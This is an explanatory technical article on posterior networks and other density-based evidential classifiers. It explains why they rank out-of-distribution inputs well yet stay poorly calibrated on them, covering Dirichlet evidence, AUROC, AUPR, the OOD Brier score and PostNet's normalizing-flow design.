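# Posterior networks and other density-based evidential models: good ranking, poor calibration on out-of-distribution inputs

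## Background: class probabilities, evidence and unfamiliar inputs

A posterior network is a neural-network classifier that gives, for every input, a probability for each class and an amount of evidence behind those probabilities. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduced the design. The network maps an input to a point in a learned feature space, and the evidence depends on the probability density at that point, which is high where training examples cluster and low where they are sparse. Later density-based evidential models also base evidence on density but use different components.

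Density-based evidential models are meant to handle inputs unlike the training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), such as a picture of a shoe given to a classifier of handwritten digits. The models often assign less evidence to OOD inputs than to ID inputs, so ranking inputs by evidence separates the two groups well. But the models still predict a class with high probability for many of the same OOD inputs, which makes them poorly calibrated on those inputs. This combination depends on how evidence is converted into a probability, which is easier to explain by starting with classifiers that don't use evidence.

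### Confidence far from the training data

Most classifiers end in a softmax function. For K classes the network computes K scores z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the largest is the model's confidence. They depend only on the differences between scores. In a ten-class problem, if one score is 7 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, the confidence is 0.99 whatever the input. The model has no eleventh output for "none of these". The usual training loss, cross-entropy, penalizes a low probability for the correct label on the training examples and does not directly constrain the scores for other inputs.

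*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this result for a large family of networks, those whose hidden units compute max(0, t), the "ReLU" function. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is scaled up to αx, with α growing, it must eventually enter one region and stay there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each score then changes linearly in α at its own rate, so the gap between the leading score and the others widens without limit, and the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical coefficients in that region, which is true of practically any normally trained network. Dividing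 all the scores by a fixed "temperature", a common repair for overconfidence, does not help, because the gaps still grow without limit.

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, increase a single input feature instead of scaling the whole input. Under similar conditions, the uncertainty settles at a fixed level, even for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. The model stays as certain far from the training data as it was at the edge of that data.

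Pixel values are bounded, however, so an image cannot move infinitely far from the data, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks on random noise, scaling it up until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a classifier of MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, confidence still exceeded 95% on 98.7% of the images for the MNIST classifier and 99.9% for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

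Real pictures of the wrong kind produce milder results. The digit classifier of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.654 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would give a confidence of 0.10. More recent figures are similar. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 58.8% for a standard digit classifier on clothing. Its standard CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 98.0% on its own test images and 84.2% on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. In each case confidence drops on the unfamiliar pictures, but much less than it should.

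*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) accepts that confident extrapolation is typical in low-dimensional problems, but argues that deeper image networks behave better because they extract features useful for their own task and so filter out much of what an OOD image contains. Its example is a small convolutional network, trained on only three digit classes, that reliably mapped clothing to the low-confidence region of its output. The averages above show that this behavior is not reliable with ten classes. Nothing in the training ensures low softmax confidence on OOD inputs, and the result also depends on chance. *Generative Cross-Entropy*, a 2026 paper on an alternative training loss, describes ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that gave highly confident labels to house numbers on individual random seeds, even though the data and loss were the same throughout.

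### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Uncertainty about a label can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a carelessly written digit could be a 0 or a 6, and more training data will not resolve which, because people who write that shape sometimes mean one and sometimes the other. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when a classifier trained on digits is given a picture of a pullover. The picture may be sharp, but the training set contained nothing like it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a usable test: epistemic uncertainty at an input is high if the model has not seen that input before, and falls once the input is added to the training set and the model is updated.

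They add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for ID inputs. If the data-generating process never produces an input, that input has no true label distribution, and so no correct degree of ambiguity to estimate. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less fixed than the examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model class and the features. For example, a digit that is ambiguous in a low-resolution scan might be clear in a higher-resolution one.

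A softmax output mixes uncertainty from overlapping classes with uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) considers a problem with two classes whose data overlap. The model may give each class probability one half because the input lies in the overlap, where even a perfect model could do no better, or because the model has no basis for a choice.

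Mukhoti and colleagues showed that the entropy of a classifier's softmax output, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the classes, does not reliably distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on MNIST with artificial, ambiguous digits added. Entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be. For pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, it could be anywhere from low to high, and different networks trained on the same data could disagree about the same picture.

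Confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones causes problems when a model selects which images a person should label next. In a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every ordinary one, selection by softmax entropy favoured inherently ambiguous images, and test accuracy peaked at 50%. Selection by low density in the feature space reached 70% with 240 labelled images.

### Counting with a Dirichlet distribution

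To separate a well-founded "one half" from an empty one, a model needs a further number that records how much stands behind its probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution supplies it. It is a distribution over class-probability vectors: where a softmax output is one vector (p₁, …, p_K), a Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each possible vector is. One positive number per class, the concentration α_c, sets its shape, and the density at a given vector is proportional to the product of the terms p_c^(α_c − 1). The sum of the concentrations is the total concentration, α₀. The mean probability of class c is

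α_c / α₀

and a larger α₀ packs the distribution more tightly around that mean. If m is the mean probability of a class, its variance is m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1).

The concentrations behave like counts. Start with α_c = 1 for every class, which makes all probability vectors equally plausible; this is the flat prior. Then add one to α_c each time a label of class c turns up. By Bayes' rule the result is again a Dirichlet distribution, with each concentration equal to the prior count plus the number of observed labels. Take ten classes, and suppose that every label observed so far belongs to the same class:

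| Observed labels of the class | α_c | α₀ | Mean probability of the class | Mean probability of each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 9 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 900 | 901 | 910 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The prior counts as ten observations in total, so eight labels raise the confidence to 0.5, and the next 892 add only another 0.49. Cutting the labels from 900 to 90 reduces the evidence tenfold but lowers the confidence only to 91/100, or 0.91. The prediction returns to roughly equal class probabilities only when the evidence is small compared with ten, not just small compared with 900.

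Unlike the softmax, the total concentration α₀ also measures how much evidence supports the class probabilities. Ninety labels of each of the ten classes and the flat prior both give a mean of 0.10 for every class, but α₀ is 910 with the labels and 10 without them. The careless digit might have 450 labels of "0" and 450 of "6", which would give a mean of about 0.50 for each and plenty of evidence that the shape is ambiguous. The pullover should have an α₀ close to 10. A low α₀ thus signals high epistemic uncertainty, while the means can express ambiguity even when α₀ is high.

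### Networks that output the counts

We cannot count labels at a single point in image space because almost every image occurs only once. For each input, the model therefore estimates a number of imagined observations, called evidence or pseudo-counts, and adds it to the prior. In 2018, two groups proposed having a neural network output this number directly.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax layer with one whose outputs cannot be negative, and treated these outputs as the evidence for each class. Adding one to each output gives the concentrations. In their ten-class example, 40 units of evidence for one class give α_c = 41 and α₀ = 50, so the class has a probability of 0.82. The training loss combines the error and variance of the predicted probabilities with a penalty that pushes evidence for wrong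 classes towards zero. They tested the method on a handwritten 1 that they rotated. An ordinary softmax network labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130, with quite high probability each time, whereas the evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees. The method became popular, but Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, have since proved that, under the cross-entropy version of the loss they analyse, a constant set by the user determines the amount of evidence.

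Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, derived the same output differently. They observed that an ordinary softmax classifier can be read as outputting a Dirichlet distribution with α_c = e^(z_c). Multiplying all the concentrations by 100 changes neither the means α_c/α₀ nor the cross-entropy loss, so standard training leaves α₀ undetermined. A prior network is trained on explicit target distributions, which determine α₀. On ID examples, the target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution around the correct class, with a total concentration chosen by the designer (1,000 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10 in their experiments). On OOD examples, the target is the flat distribution, with every α_c equal to 1.

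This requires out-of-distribution examples during training. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs of other objects, for the CIFAR-10 model, and synthetic images for the digit model. Charpentier and colleagues objected that such examples are often unavailable and that no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. A network that has learned to give a flat output on one kind of unfamiliar image may not do so on another.

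A more basic problem, which evidential deep learning shares, is that the concentrations are free outputs, so nothing bounds the counts on inputs the network has never seen. Over the whole input space, the imagined observations can far outnumber the real ones in the training set. When Charpentier and colleagues trained a prior network on digits with random noise as its only OOD examples, its predictions became more confident farther from the data. The ray argument of Hein and colleagues suggests why. If the evidence is the output of a ReLU network, then far enough along a ray it either stays constant or grows without limit.

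In the same paper, Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for networks whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points, and so fade with distance. Far from the data, the predictions of these networks approach even odds. This suggests making evidence fade away from the data too, which requires a quantity with a limited total, such as a probability density. A density assigns every point a non-negative number, and its integral over a region is the probability of that region, so its integral over the whole space is one. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that transforms a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a complicated one. Accounting exactly for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space gives a density that still integrates to one. Posterior networks multiply such a density by the number of training examples, which fixes the total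 evidence, so more evidence in one place leaves less for the rest of the space.

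## Ranking and calibration on out-of-distribution inputs

A model ranks out-of-distribution inputs well if it is more uncertain about them than about in-distribution inputs. It is well calibrated on them if the class probabilities it gives them are neither too high nor too low. Researchers agree on what ranking means, but they use "calibration" for at least three different properties, one of which is close to ranking.

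### How to measure ranking

Measuring ranking requires an uncertainty score u(x) for every input, with higher values for less certainty. For an evidential model the score can be the total concentration with its sign reversed, −α₀. For a softmax classifier it can be one minus the top probability. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve comes from moving a threshold through all possible scores and plotting, at each position, the share of OOD inputs above the threshold against the share of ID inputs above it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the area a simpler reading. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input:

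AUROC = P(u(x_out) > u(x_in))

The AUROC is the fraction of OOD–ID pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score, with ties counted as one half. It is 1 when every OOD input scores above every ID input, and about 0.5 when scores are random. Suppose a lower total concentration gives a higher score, three ID inputs have total concentrations of 900, 700 and 300, and three OOD inputs have 400, 100 and 50. The OOD input has the lower concentration in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 400 against 300), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

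The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If g is strictly increasing, then g(u(x_out)) > g(u(x_in)) exactly when u(x_out) > u(x_in), so replacing u with g(u) does not change the AUROC. Dividing all six concentrations by 100, or taking their logarithms, still gives 0.89.

AUROC therefore cannot detect overconfidence. A classifier with a top probability of 0.999 on every ID input and 0.99 on every OOD input has an AUROC of 1, and so does one with 0.95 and 0.10. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a softmax digit classifier separated digits from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with an AUROC of 0.96, although its top probability on the characters averaged 0.86. For uniform random noise, the AUROC was 0.99 and the average top probability was 0.83. They concluded that softmax probabilities work well for detection but are misleading as measures of confidence.

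The invariance holds for transformations of the score, but not for every rescaling inside a network. Multiplying every input's evidence by the same constant keeps the order of α₀. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing the softmax scores by a temperature can change the order of the top probabilities. Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs. On input A, one rival class trails the leader by 2 and the other eight trail by 20, so the top probability is 0.88. On input B, all nine rivals trail by 6, so it is 0.98. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, and the top probabilities become 0.73 for A and 0.69 for B, which makes A the more certain input instead of B.

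*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found no work on OOD detection that omitted AUROC. Many papers also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). With OOD inputs as the positive class, recall is the share of OOD inputs that score above the threshold, and precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that are OOD. Like AUROC, AUPR depends only on the order of the scores, so an increasing transformation does not change it.

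Precision, however, depends on how many OOD inputs the test contains. A threshold that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of ID inputs has a precision of 0.90 when the test contains equal numbers of both. Precision falls to 0.64 with one OOD input for every five ID inputs, the ratio used in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), and to 0.08 with one for every hundred. The AUROC is the same in all three cases because it compares one OOD input with one ID input at a time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, accordingly recommends AUROC as the main measure and AUPR as a secondary one.

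An uninformative score flags the same share of positive and negative inputs at any threshold, so its AUPR equals the share of inputs that are positive, as *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) notes. In ablation tests by Carlotti and colleagues, one version of their model always predicted equal probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.50 throughout, but its AUPR was 0.50 against CIFAR-100, 0.57 against Omniglot and 0.72 against the SVHN house numbers, which outnumber the CIFAR-10 test images by about 2.6 to 1. They also trained models to tell galaxies from quasars by their spectra, with stars as OOD inputs. The stars were so numerous that every method had an AUPR above 0.98, including one with an AUROC of 0.49.

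The AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared CIFAR-10 with photographs of scenes, the AUPR was 0.97 with the scenes as positives and 0.89 with the CIFAR-10 images as positives. These values are hard to interpret without their baselines, since random scoring would have given 0.67 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

### Three meanings of calibration

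In its most common meaning, calibration is agreement between stated probability and accuracy. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, give the formal condition. Write ŷ for the predicted class and q for its probability. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value r,

P(Y = ŷ | q = r) = r

If a well-calibrated classifier labels 100 images "dog" with a probability of 0.8 each, 80 of them should show a dog. The expected calibration error measures how far a classifier departs from this. To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

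Accuracy requires a correct label, which only some OOD inputs have. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) separate inputs that have one from inputs that don't. A blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so they could measure calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images gave good calibration on ordinary test images but not on strongly distorted ones.

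An image of a house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so any class a CIFAR-10 model predicts for it is wrong. Confidence would have to be zero to match accuracy, but the largest of ten probabilities is always at least 0.10. For such inputs, Ovadia and colleagues reported the distributions of confidence and entropy instead of a calibration error. Tian and colleagues describe the same split in the field, where researchers study calibration on images with a changed style and detection on images with new classes. Calibration results on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence of how a model treats images from new classes.

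Calibration can also mean that uncertainty goes together with error. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared six methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass through the network, including posterior networks. Most of these methods produce an uncertainty score that is not a probability, so they used AUROC to test how well the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones on corrupted images, with wrong predictions in place of OOD inputs. They also introduced a measure that sorts predictions from most to least certain and compares the accuracy of each leading portion with the accuracy under a random order. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

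Postels and colleagues call a model calibrated if it is less certain when it is wrong than when it is right. They describe this as a relaxation of calibrated probabilities, because the absolute size of the uncertainty plays no role. It measures ranking, as OOD detection does, but it compares correct with incorrect predictions instead of in-distribution with OOD inputs. A model with a confidence of 0.999 when it is right and 0.99 when it is wrong therefore gets a perfect result. Postels and colleagues concluded that many of the methods they tested are poorly calibrated under distribution shift despite competitive OOD detection. Because this finding is about how the methods rank their errors, it leaves open whether their class probabilities on OOD inputs are too high.

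The remaining meaning of calibration applies when no class is correct. The model should then return to its prior probabilities, which are 0.10 each under a flat prior over ten classes. Ovadia and colleagues describe this as high entropy on completely OOD data, and Carlotti and colleagues as closeness to the uniform distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, states only that epistemic uncertainty should be high outside the training set. A model can meet this weaker requirement without returning to the prior, because even a tenfold drop in evidence may barely lower its confidence. Returning to the prior is the relevant sense of calibration for posterior networks on OOD inputs, since their class probabilities should approach the prior as the evidence approaches zero.

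A model that does well on one of these properties may not do well on another. Song and colleagues trained ultrasound classifiers on two image collections, and a plain classifier with temperature scaling met their criterion for calibrated probabilities on both. On one collection, however, they could not rule out that its AUROC for separating OOD scans was at least 0.03 lower than that of a more elaborate evidential network. They recommend evaluating calibration and behaviour under distribution shift separately.

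### The OOD Brier score

The Brier score measures the size of probabilities directly. For an input with a known label it is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. On OOD inputs Carlotti and colleagues replace that vector with the uniform distribution. With C classes and predicted probabilities p_c, the score is

Σ(p_c − 1/C)² = Σp_c² − (2/C)Σp_c + C·(1/C²) = Σp_c² − 1/C

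The last step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. The score is 0 for a uniform prediction and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/C when one class has all the probability. The maximum is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten, so a score of 0.25 is half the maximum in a two-class problem but just over a quarter of it in a ten-class problem. Ovadia and colleagues divide the ordinary Brier score by the number of classes; doing the same here would lower the ten-class maximum to 0.09.

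To get a feeling for the scale, suppose that the top class has probability q and the other nine share the remainder equally. Then Σp_c² = q² + (1 − q)²/9, and subtracting 1/10 gives

score = (10/9)(q − 0.1)²

| Top probability q | OOD Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 |

Carlotti and colleagues measured a score of 0.492 for a posterior network trained on digits, which corresponds to a top probability of about 0.77. This conversion is only illustrative, because a published score is an average over thousands of inputs and the remaining probability is rarely spread evenly. If the network gives half the inputs a top probability of 1 and the other half a uniform distribution, the average score is 0.45. The formula converts that to a top probability of 0.74, but the average top probability is 0.55. An input with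 probability 0.5 on each of two classes scores 0.40, the same as one with 0.70 on a single class and the rest spread evenly.

Both departures raise the converted value, so it is an upper bound on the average top probability. The sum Σp_c² can never exceed the top probability, so the average top probability is also at least the score plus 0.1. A score of 0.492 therefore means an average top probability between 0.59 and 0.77, far above 0.10.

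### Whether uniform is the right target

The OOD Brier score treats every departure from uniform as an error. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. None of the model's classes is correct for the input.
2. The input therefore gives no reason to prefer one class to another.
3. Without such a reason, the predicted probabilities should equal the prior.
4. The prior gives every class the same probability.

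No experiment can confirm the conclusion by counting labels, because these inputs have none. The conclusion is a norm for what a model should report when it lacks information, and its validity depends on the argument for it.

The step from "no class is correct" to "there is no reason to prefer one" is the most doubtful, especially for near-OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The learned features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a common detector based on distance in the feature space reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A dog resembles a cat more than a truck, so a prediction that leans towards "cat" reflects a real similarity. Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier's uncertainty to detect OOD inputs confuses uncertainty about which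 known label fits with uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution.

This objection to a uniform target is strong for softmax classifiers, whose probabilities are conditional on the input belonging to one of the known classes. It is weaker for evidential models, whose probabilities combine the input's resemblance to each class with the amount of evidence. Such a model could give a dog a somewhat higher than uniform probability of being a cat and still stay close to the prior. The objection is also weaker for inputs far from the training data. If a classifier of animals and vehicles confidently labels a house number, resemblance to a class does not justify the label. A high OOD Brier score is therefore clearer evidence of a fault on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD ones, where some departure from uniform may be legitimate.

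Assuming an equal prior is harmless for digits and CIFAR-10, whose classes are nearly equal in size, but it matters when class sizes differ. In the astronomical test of Carlotti and colleagues, about 77% of the ID spectra are of quasars. A model that fell back on these class frequencies for every star would have an OOD Brier score of about 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.5, even though the star's spectrum would not have shifted its prediction away from those frequencies.

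*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) uses a different target. It adds a "none of these" class and treats it as the correct label for every OOD input. This defines accuracy on all inputs, so ordinary calibration can be measured on OOD inputs too. A good prediction on an OOD input puts most of its probability on the extra class, however the remainder is divided among the other classes. Seen this way, the uniform distribution substitutes for an output that most classifiers lack.

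Another objection to the OOD Brier score is that a model that ignores its input and always predicts equal probabilities gets a perfect score. Carlotti and colleagues tested such a model, which scored 0.0000 on all four OOD sets with an accuracy of about 10%. Ordinary calibration has the same weakness. As Ovadia and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless. The objection therefore does not show that the target is wrong, but the OOD score does need to be read together with results on ID inputs, where the uniform model's Brier score was 0.9 and a good digit classifier's is about 0.01.

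A more practical objection is that many systems may not need calibrated probabilities on OOD inputs. In the standard procedure, which Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe, the designer sets a threshold on epistemic uncertainty, often so that it rejects the most uncertain 5% of ID validation inputs. The system abstains on inputs above the threshold and classifies the rest. Nobody uses the class probabilities of a rejected input, so a probability of 0.98 or even 1 does no harm. The procedure works if OOD inputs land above the threshold, which depends only on how inputs rank by uncertainty.

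Rejecting uncertain inputs misses some OOD inputs, and those keep the class probabilities the classifier gave them. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz applied a 5% threshold to an ImageNet classifier with four different uncertainty scores. On NINCO, a set of images that look similar to ImageNet's but belong to none of its classes, the classifier gave an ordinary class label to 30.8% of the images with the best score and 77.2% with the worst. On a set of textures, which should be easier, the range was 10.5% to 52.9%. They add that the procedure either abstains or classifies with full confidence, and that it may reject inputs that are easy to classify. Their alternative relabels the most uncertain 5% of ID validation images as "none of these" and learns to convert the uncertainty score into a score for that class. This modestly reduced the calibration error on NINCO, by between 1.5 and 4.1 percentage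 points.

Other systems set no threshold on epistemic uncertainty and calculate with the class probabilities directly, for instance to weigh gains against losses or to combine a classifier with a second source of information. Suppose a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 10. If the action is correct with probability p, its expected gain is p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 0.91. The system will therefore act on every OOD input if its model gives them a top probability of 0.99, and on none if the model gives them 0.10, though both models may have an AUROC of 1. With a posterior network, rejecting inputs by α₀ requires only good ranking, whereas calculating with α_c/α₀ also requires the evidence on OOD inputs to be small compared with the prior counts.

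## How posterior networks turn a learned density into evidence

The way a model calculates evidence determines whether the evidence on an OOD input is small compared with the prior counts. The Posterior Network (PostNet) learns a separate density for each class and multiplies it by the number of training examples in that class to get the evidence. Later models change the density, the multiplier or the training procedure.

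### From an input to class probabilities

PostNet's encoder is an ordinary neural network f that maps an input x to a latent vector z = f(x) with few coordinates. When Carlotti and colleagues trained PostNet on handwritten digits, they reduced each image's 784 pixel values to six latent coordinates. Charpentier and colleagues chose to estimate density in this latent space instead of on the pixels because density estimation gets harder with more dimensions, and because some generative models of whole images had failed to distinguish ID from OOD images. A small latent space trained on class labels should keep the features that matter for classification. Performance fell when they gave the latent space too many dimensions.

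A batch-normalization layer follows the encoder and standardizes each latent coordinate across a batch. This keeps the latent vectors in the region where the density model initially assigns noticeable density. If the encoder placed them far outside it, nearly every density would be close to zero and training would get little signal. The layer made a large difference when Charpentier and colleagues trained only the density model on top of a pretrained encoder. On Sensorless Drive, a set of electric-motor measurements, accuracy was 98% with the layer and 15% without it.

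The density model consists of one normalizing flow for each class. The flow for class c moves a latent point z to a new position g(z), where a standard Gaussian density p₀ applies. The density at the original point is

p(z|c) = p₀(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|

where the determinant measures how much g expands volumes near z. In one dimension, if g(z) = 2z, the density is 2·p₀(2z). This curve is half as wide as the original Gaussian and twice as high, so the area under it is still one. PostNet normally uses radial flows, which push points away from a learned centre z₀ or pull them towards it:

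g(z) = z + b(z − z₀)/(a + r)

Here r is the distance from z to z₀, and a and b are learned numbers. The displacement never exceeds |b|, so the density far from the centre falls off much as a Gaussian does. Stacking several radial layers produces more complicated shapes. Charpentier and colleagues also tried mixtures of Gaussians and a more flexible type of flow, and both worked reasonably well. They chose radial flows because these are stable and small, with about 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million in the largest encoder they used.

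The evidence for class c is the density multiplied by N_c, the number of training examples in that class:

β_c = N_c · p(z|c)

PostNet adds this to a prior count of one per class, so the concentrations are α_c = 1 + β_c. With C classes, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution gives the predicted probability:

α_c/α₀ = (1 + N_c · p(z|c)) / (C + Σ_k N_k · p(z|k))

As an example, suppose there are ten classes, the latent space has two dimensions, and one class has 5,000 training examples that follow a standard Gaussian. Suppose also that the other classes lie so far away that their densities are negligible here. The density at the centre is 1/(2π), or 0.159, which gives 796 units of evidence. Moving away from the centre changes the prediction as follows:

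| Distance from the centre | Share of the class's training examples farther out | Evidence for the class | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 796 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 61% | 483 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 14% | 108 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 8.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0004% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

As PostNet should, the model is confident where most of the training examples lie and returns to the prior a short distance beyond them. Most of the change in probability happens between distances 2 and 4, where the evidence falls from well above the ten prior counts to well below them.

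An ambiguous digit that lies where the clusters for "0" and "6" overlap has a high density under both flows, so the model predicts a probability near one half for each class, with a high total concentration.

### The two limits

The formula for the mean is easier to interpret when written as a weighted average. Let N be the total number of training examples and p(z) the density of all classes together, with each class weighted by its share N_c/N. Bayes' theorem gives the class probabilities that the flows imply at z:

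p(c|z) = N_c · p(z|c) / (N · p(z))

Substituting N · p(z) · p(c|z) for the evidence N_c · p(z|c) gives

α_c/α₀ = w · p(c|z) + (1 − w) · (1/C), with w = N · p(z) / (C + N · p(z))

PostNet mixes the learned class probabilities p(c|z) with the uniform prior, and the weight w on the learned probabilities depends on the total evidence N · p(z). As the density p(z) grows, w approaches 1 and the prediction approaches p(c|z), while as the density approaches zero, so does w, and the probability of every class approaches 1/C. The two parts have equal weight when the total evidence equals the number of classes, C.

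Charpentier and colleagues describe the high-density limit as the true class probabilities. But they derive it for a fixed encoder and fixed flows, so the limit is the p(c|z) that the flows have learned. This matches the true probabilities only if the flows are accurate and the encoder has not discarded information about the class. The low-density limit does not depend on either condition, but it applies only to inputs that the encoder maps to regions of very low density.

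### The loss

PostNet trains the encoder and the flows together with a single loss. For a training example with correct class y, the loss is

E[−log p_y] − λ · H(Dir(α)), with λ = 10⁻⁵

The expectation is over class-probability vectors drawn from the predicted Dirichlet distribution, and H is the entropy of that distribution. The total loss is the average over the training examples.

The first term is an expected cross-entropy. It has the exact value ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments. No sampling is necessary. With ten classes and all the evidence β on the correct class, the difference simplifies to

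1/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 2) + … + 1/(β + 9)

The first term of the loss, the expected cross-entropy, falls from 2.83 with no evidence to 0.095 with 90 units of evidence for the correct class and 0.0099 with 900. With no evidence, the mean probability of the correct class is 0.10, and ordinary cross-entropy applied to that mean would be only 2.30. The expected value is higher because a flat Dirichlet distribution includes many vectors that give the correct class almost no probability. The first term therefore penalizes a widely spread distribution as well as a wrong mean.

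The second term does the opposite: it rewards predictions with little evidence, because the loss subtracts entropy, which is highest for the flat Dirichlet distribution. With a weight of 1 on the entropy, the two terms would form the standard objective of variational inference (a method for approximating a Bayesian posterior) with a flat prior. The weight of 10⁻⁵ makes the pull towards the flat distribution very weak. Charpentier and colleagues reported that changing this weight had fairly little effect on their results.

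PostNet's loss has no separate term for fitting the density. The flows learn because higher density at a training example means more evidence for its class, which lowers the expected cross-entropy. The encoder can also lower the expected cross-entropy by moving the example to where the density for its class is already high. PostNet's density is therefore learned through classification, whereas a conventional density model is trained to maximize the likelihood of the observed data.

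Charpentier and colleagues tested the parts of this design on Sensorless Drive, leaving two of its eleven classes out of training as OOD inputs. When they ranked inputs by evidence, with ID inputs as positives, the jointly trained model had an AUPR of 0.89. Training the flows on top of a pre-trained encoder lowered it to 0.72, and removing the flows lowered it to 0.31. They attribute the drop to 0.31 to the missing normalized density, but removing the flows also lowered accuracy from 98% to 55%, so that model's problems were not limited to OOD inputs.

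### Why high density in one place means low density elsewhere

PostNet never sees an OOD input during training, so nothing in the loss directly lowers the evidence on such inputs. The design relies on normalization instead. Each flow's density integrates to one over the latent space, so the evidence for class c integrates to N_c:

∫ N_c · p(z|c) dz = N_c

The class totals add up to N, which Charpentier and colleagues call a certainty budget. Because this budget is fixed, raising the density around the training examples lowers the density elsewhere, so the model can learn to be uncertain about unfamiliar regions from the training examples alone.

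A density is an amount per unit of volume, so the evidence β_c is the number of training examples of class c per unit of latent volume around z. If a region with a volume of 2 contains 400 of them and the flow fits well, the evidence there averages 200. This value depends on the unit of length in the latent space, and no unit is the natural choice. If the Gaussian cluster in the example above were ten times narrower in both directions, every evidence value in the table would be a hundred times larger at the same relative distance from the centre.

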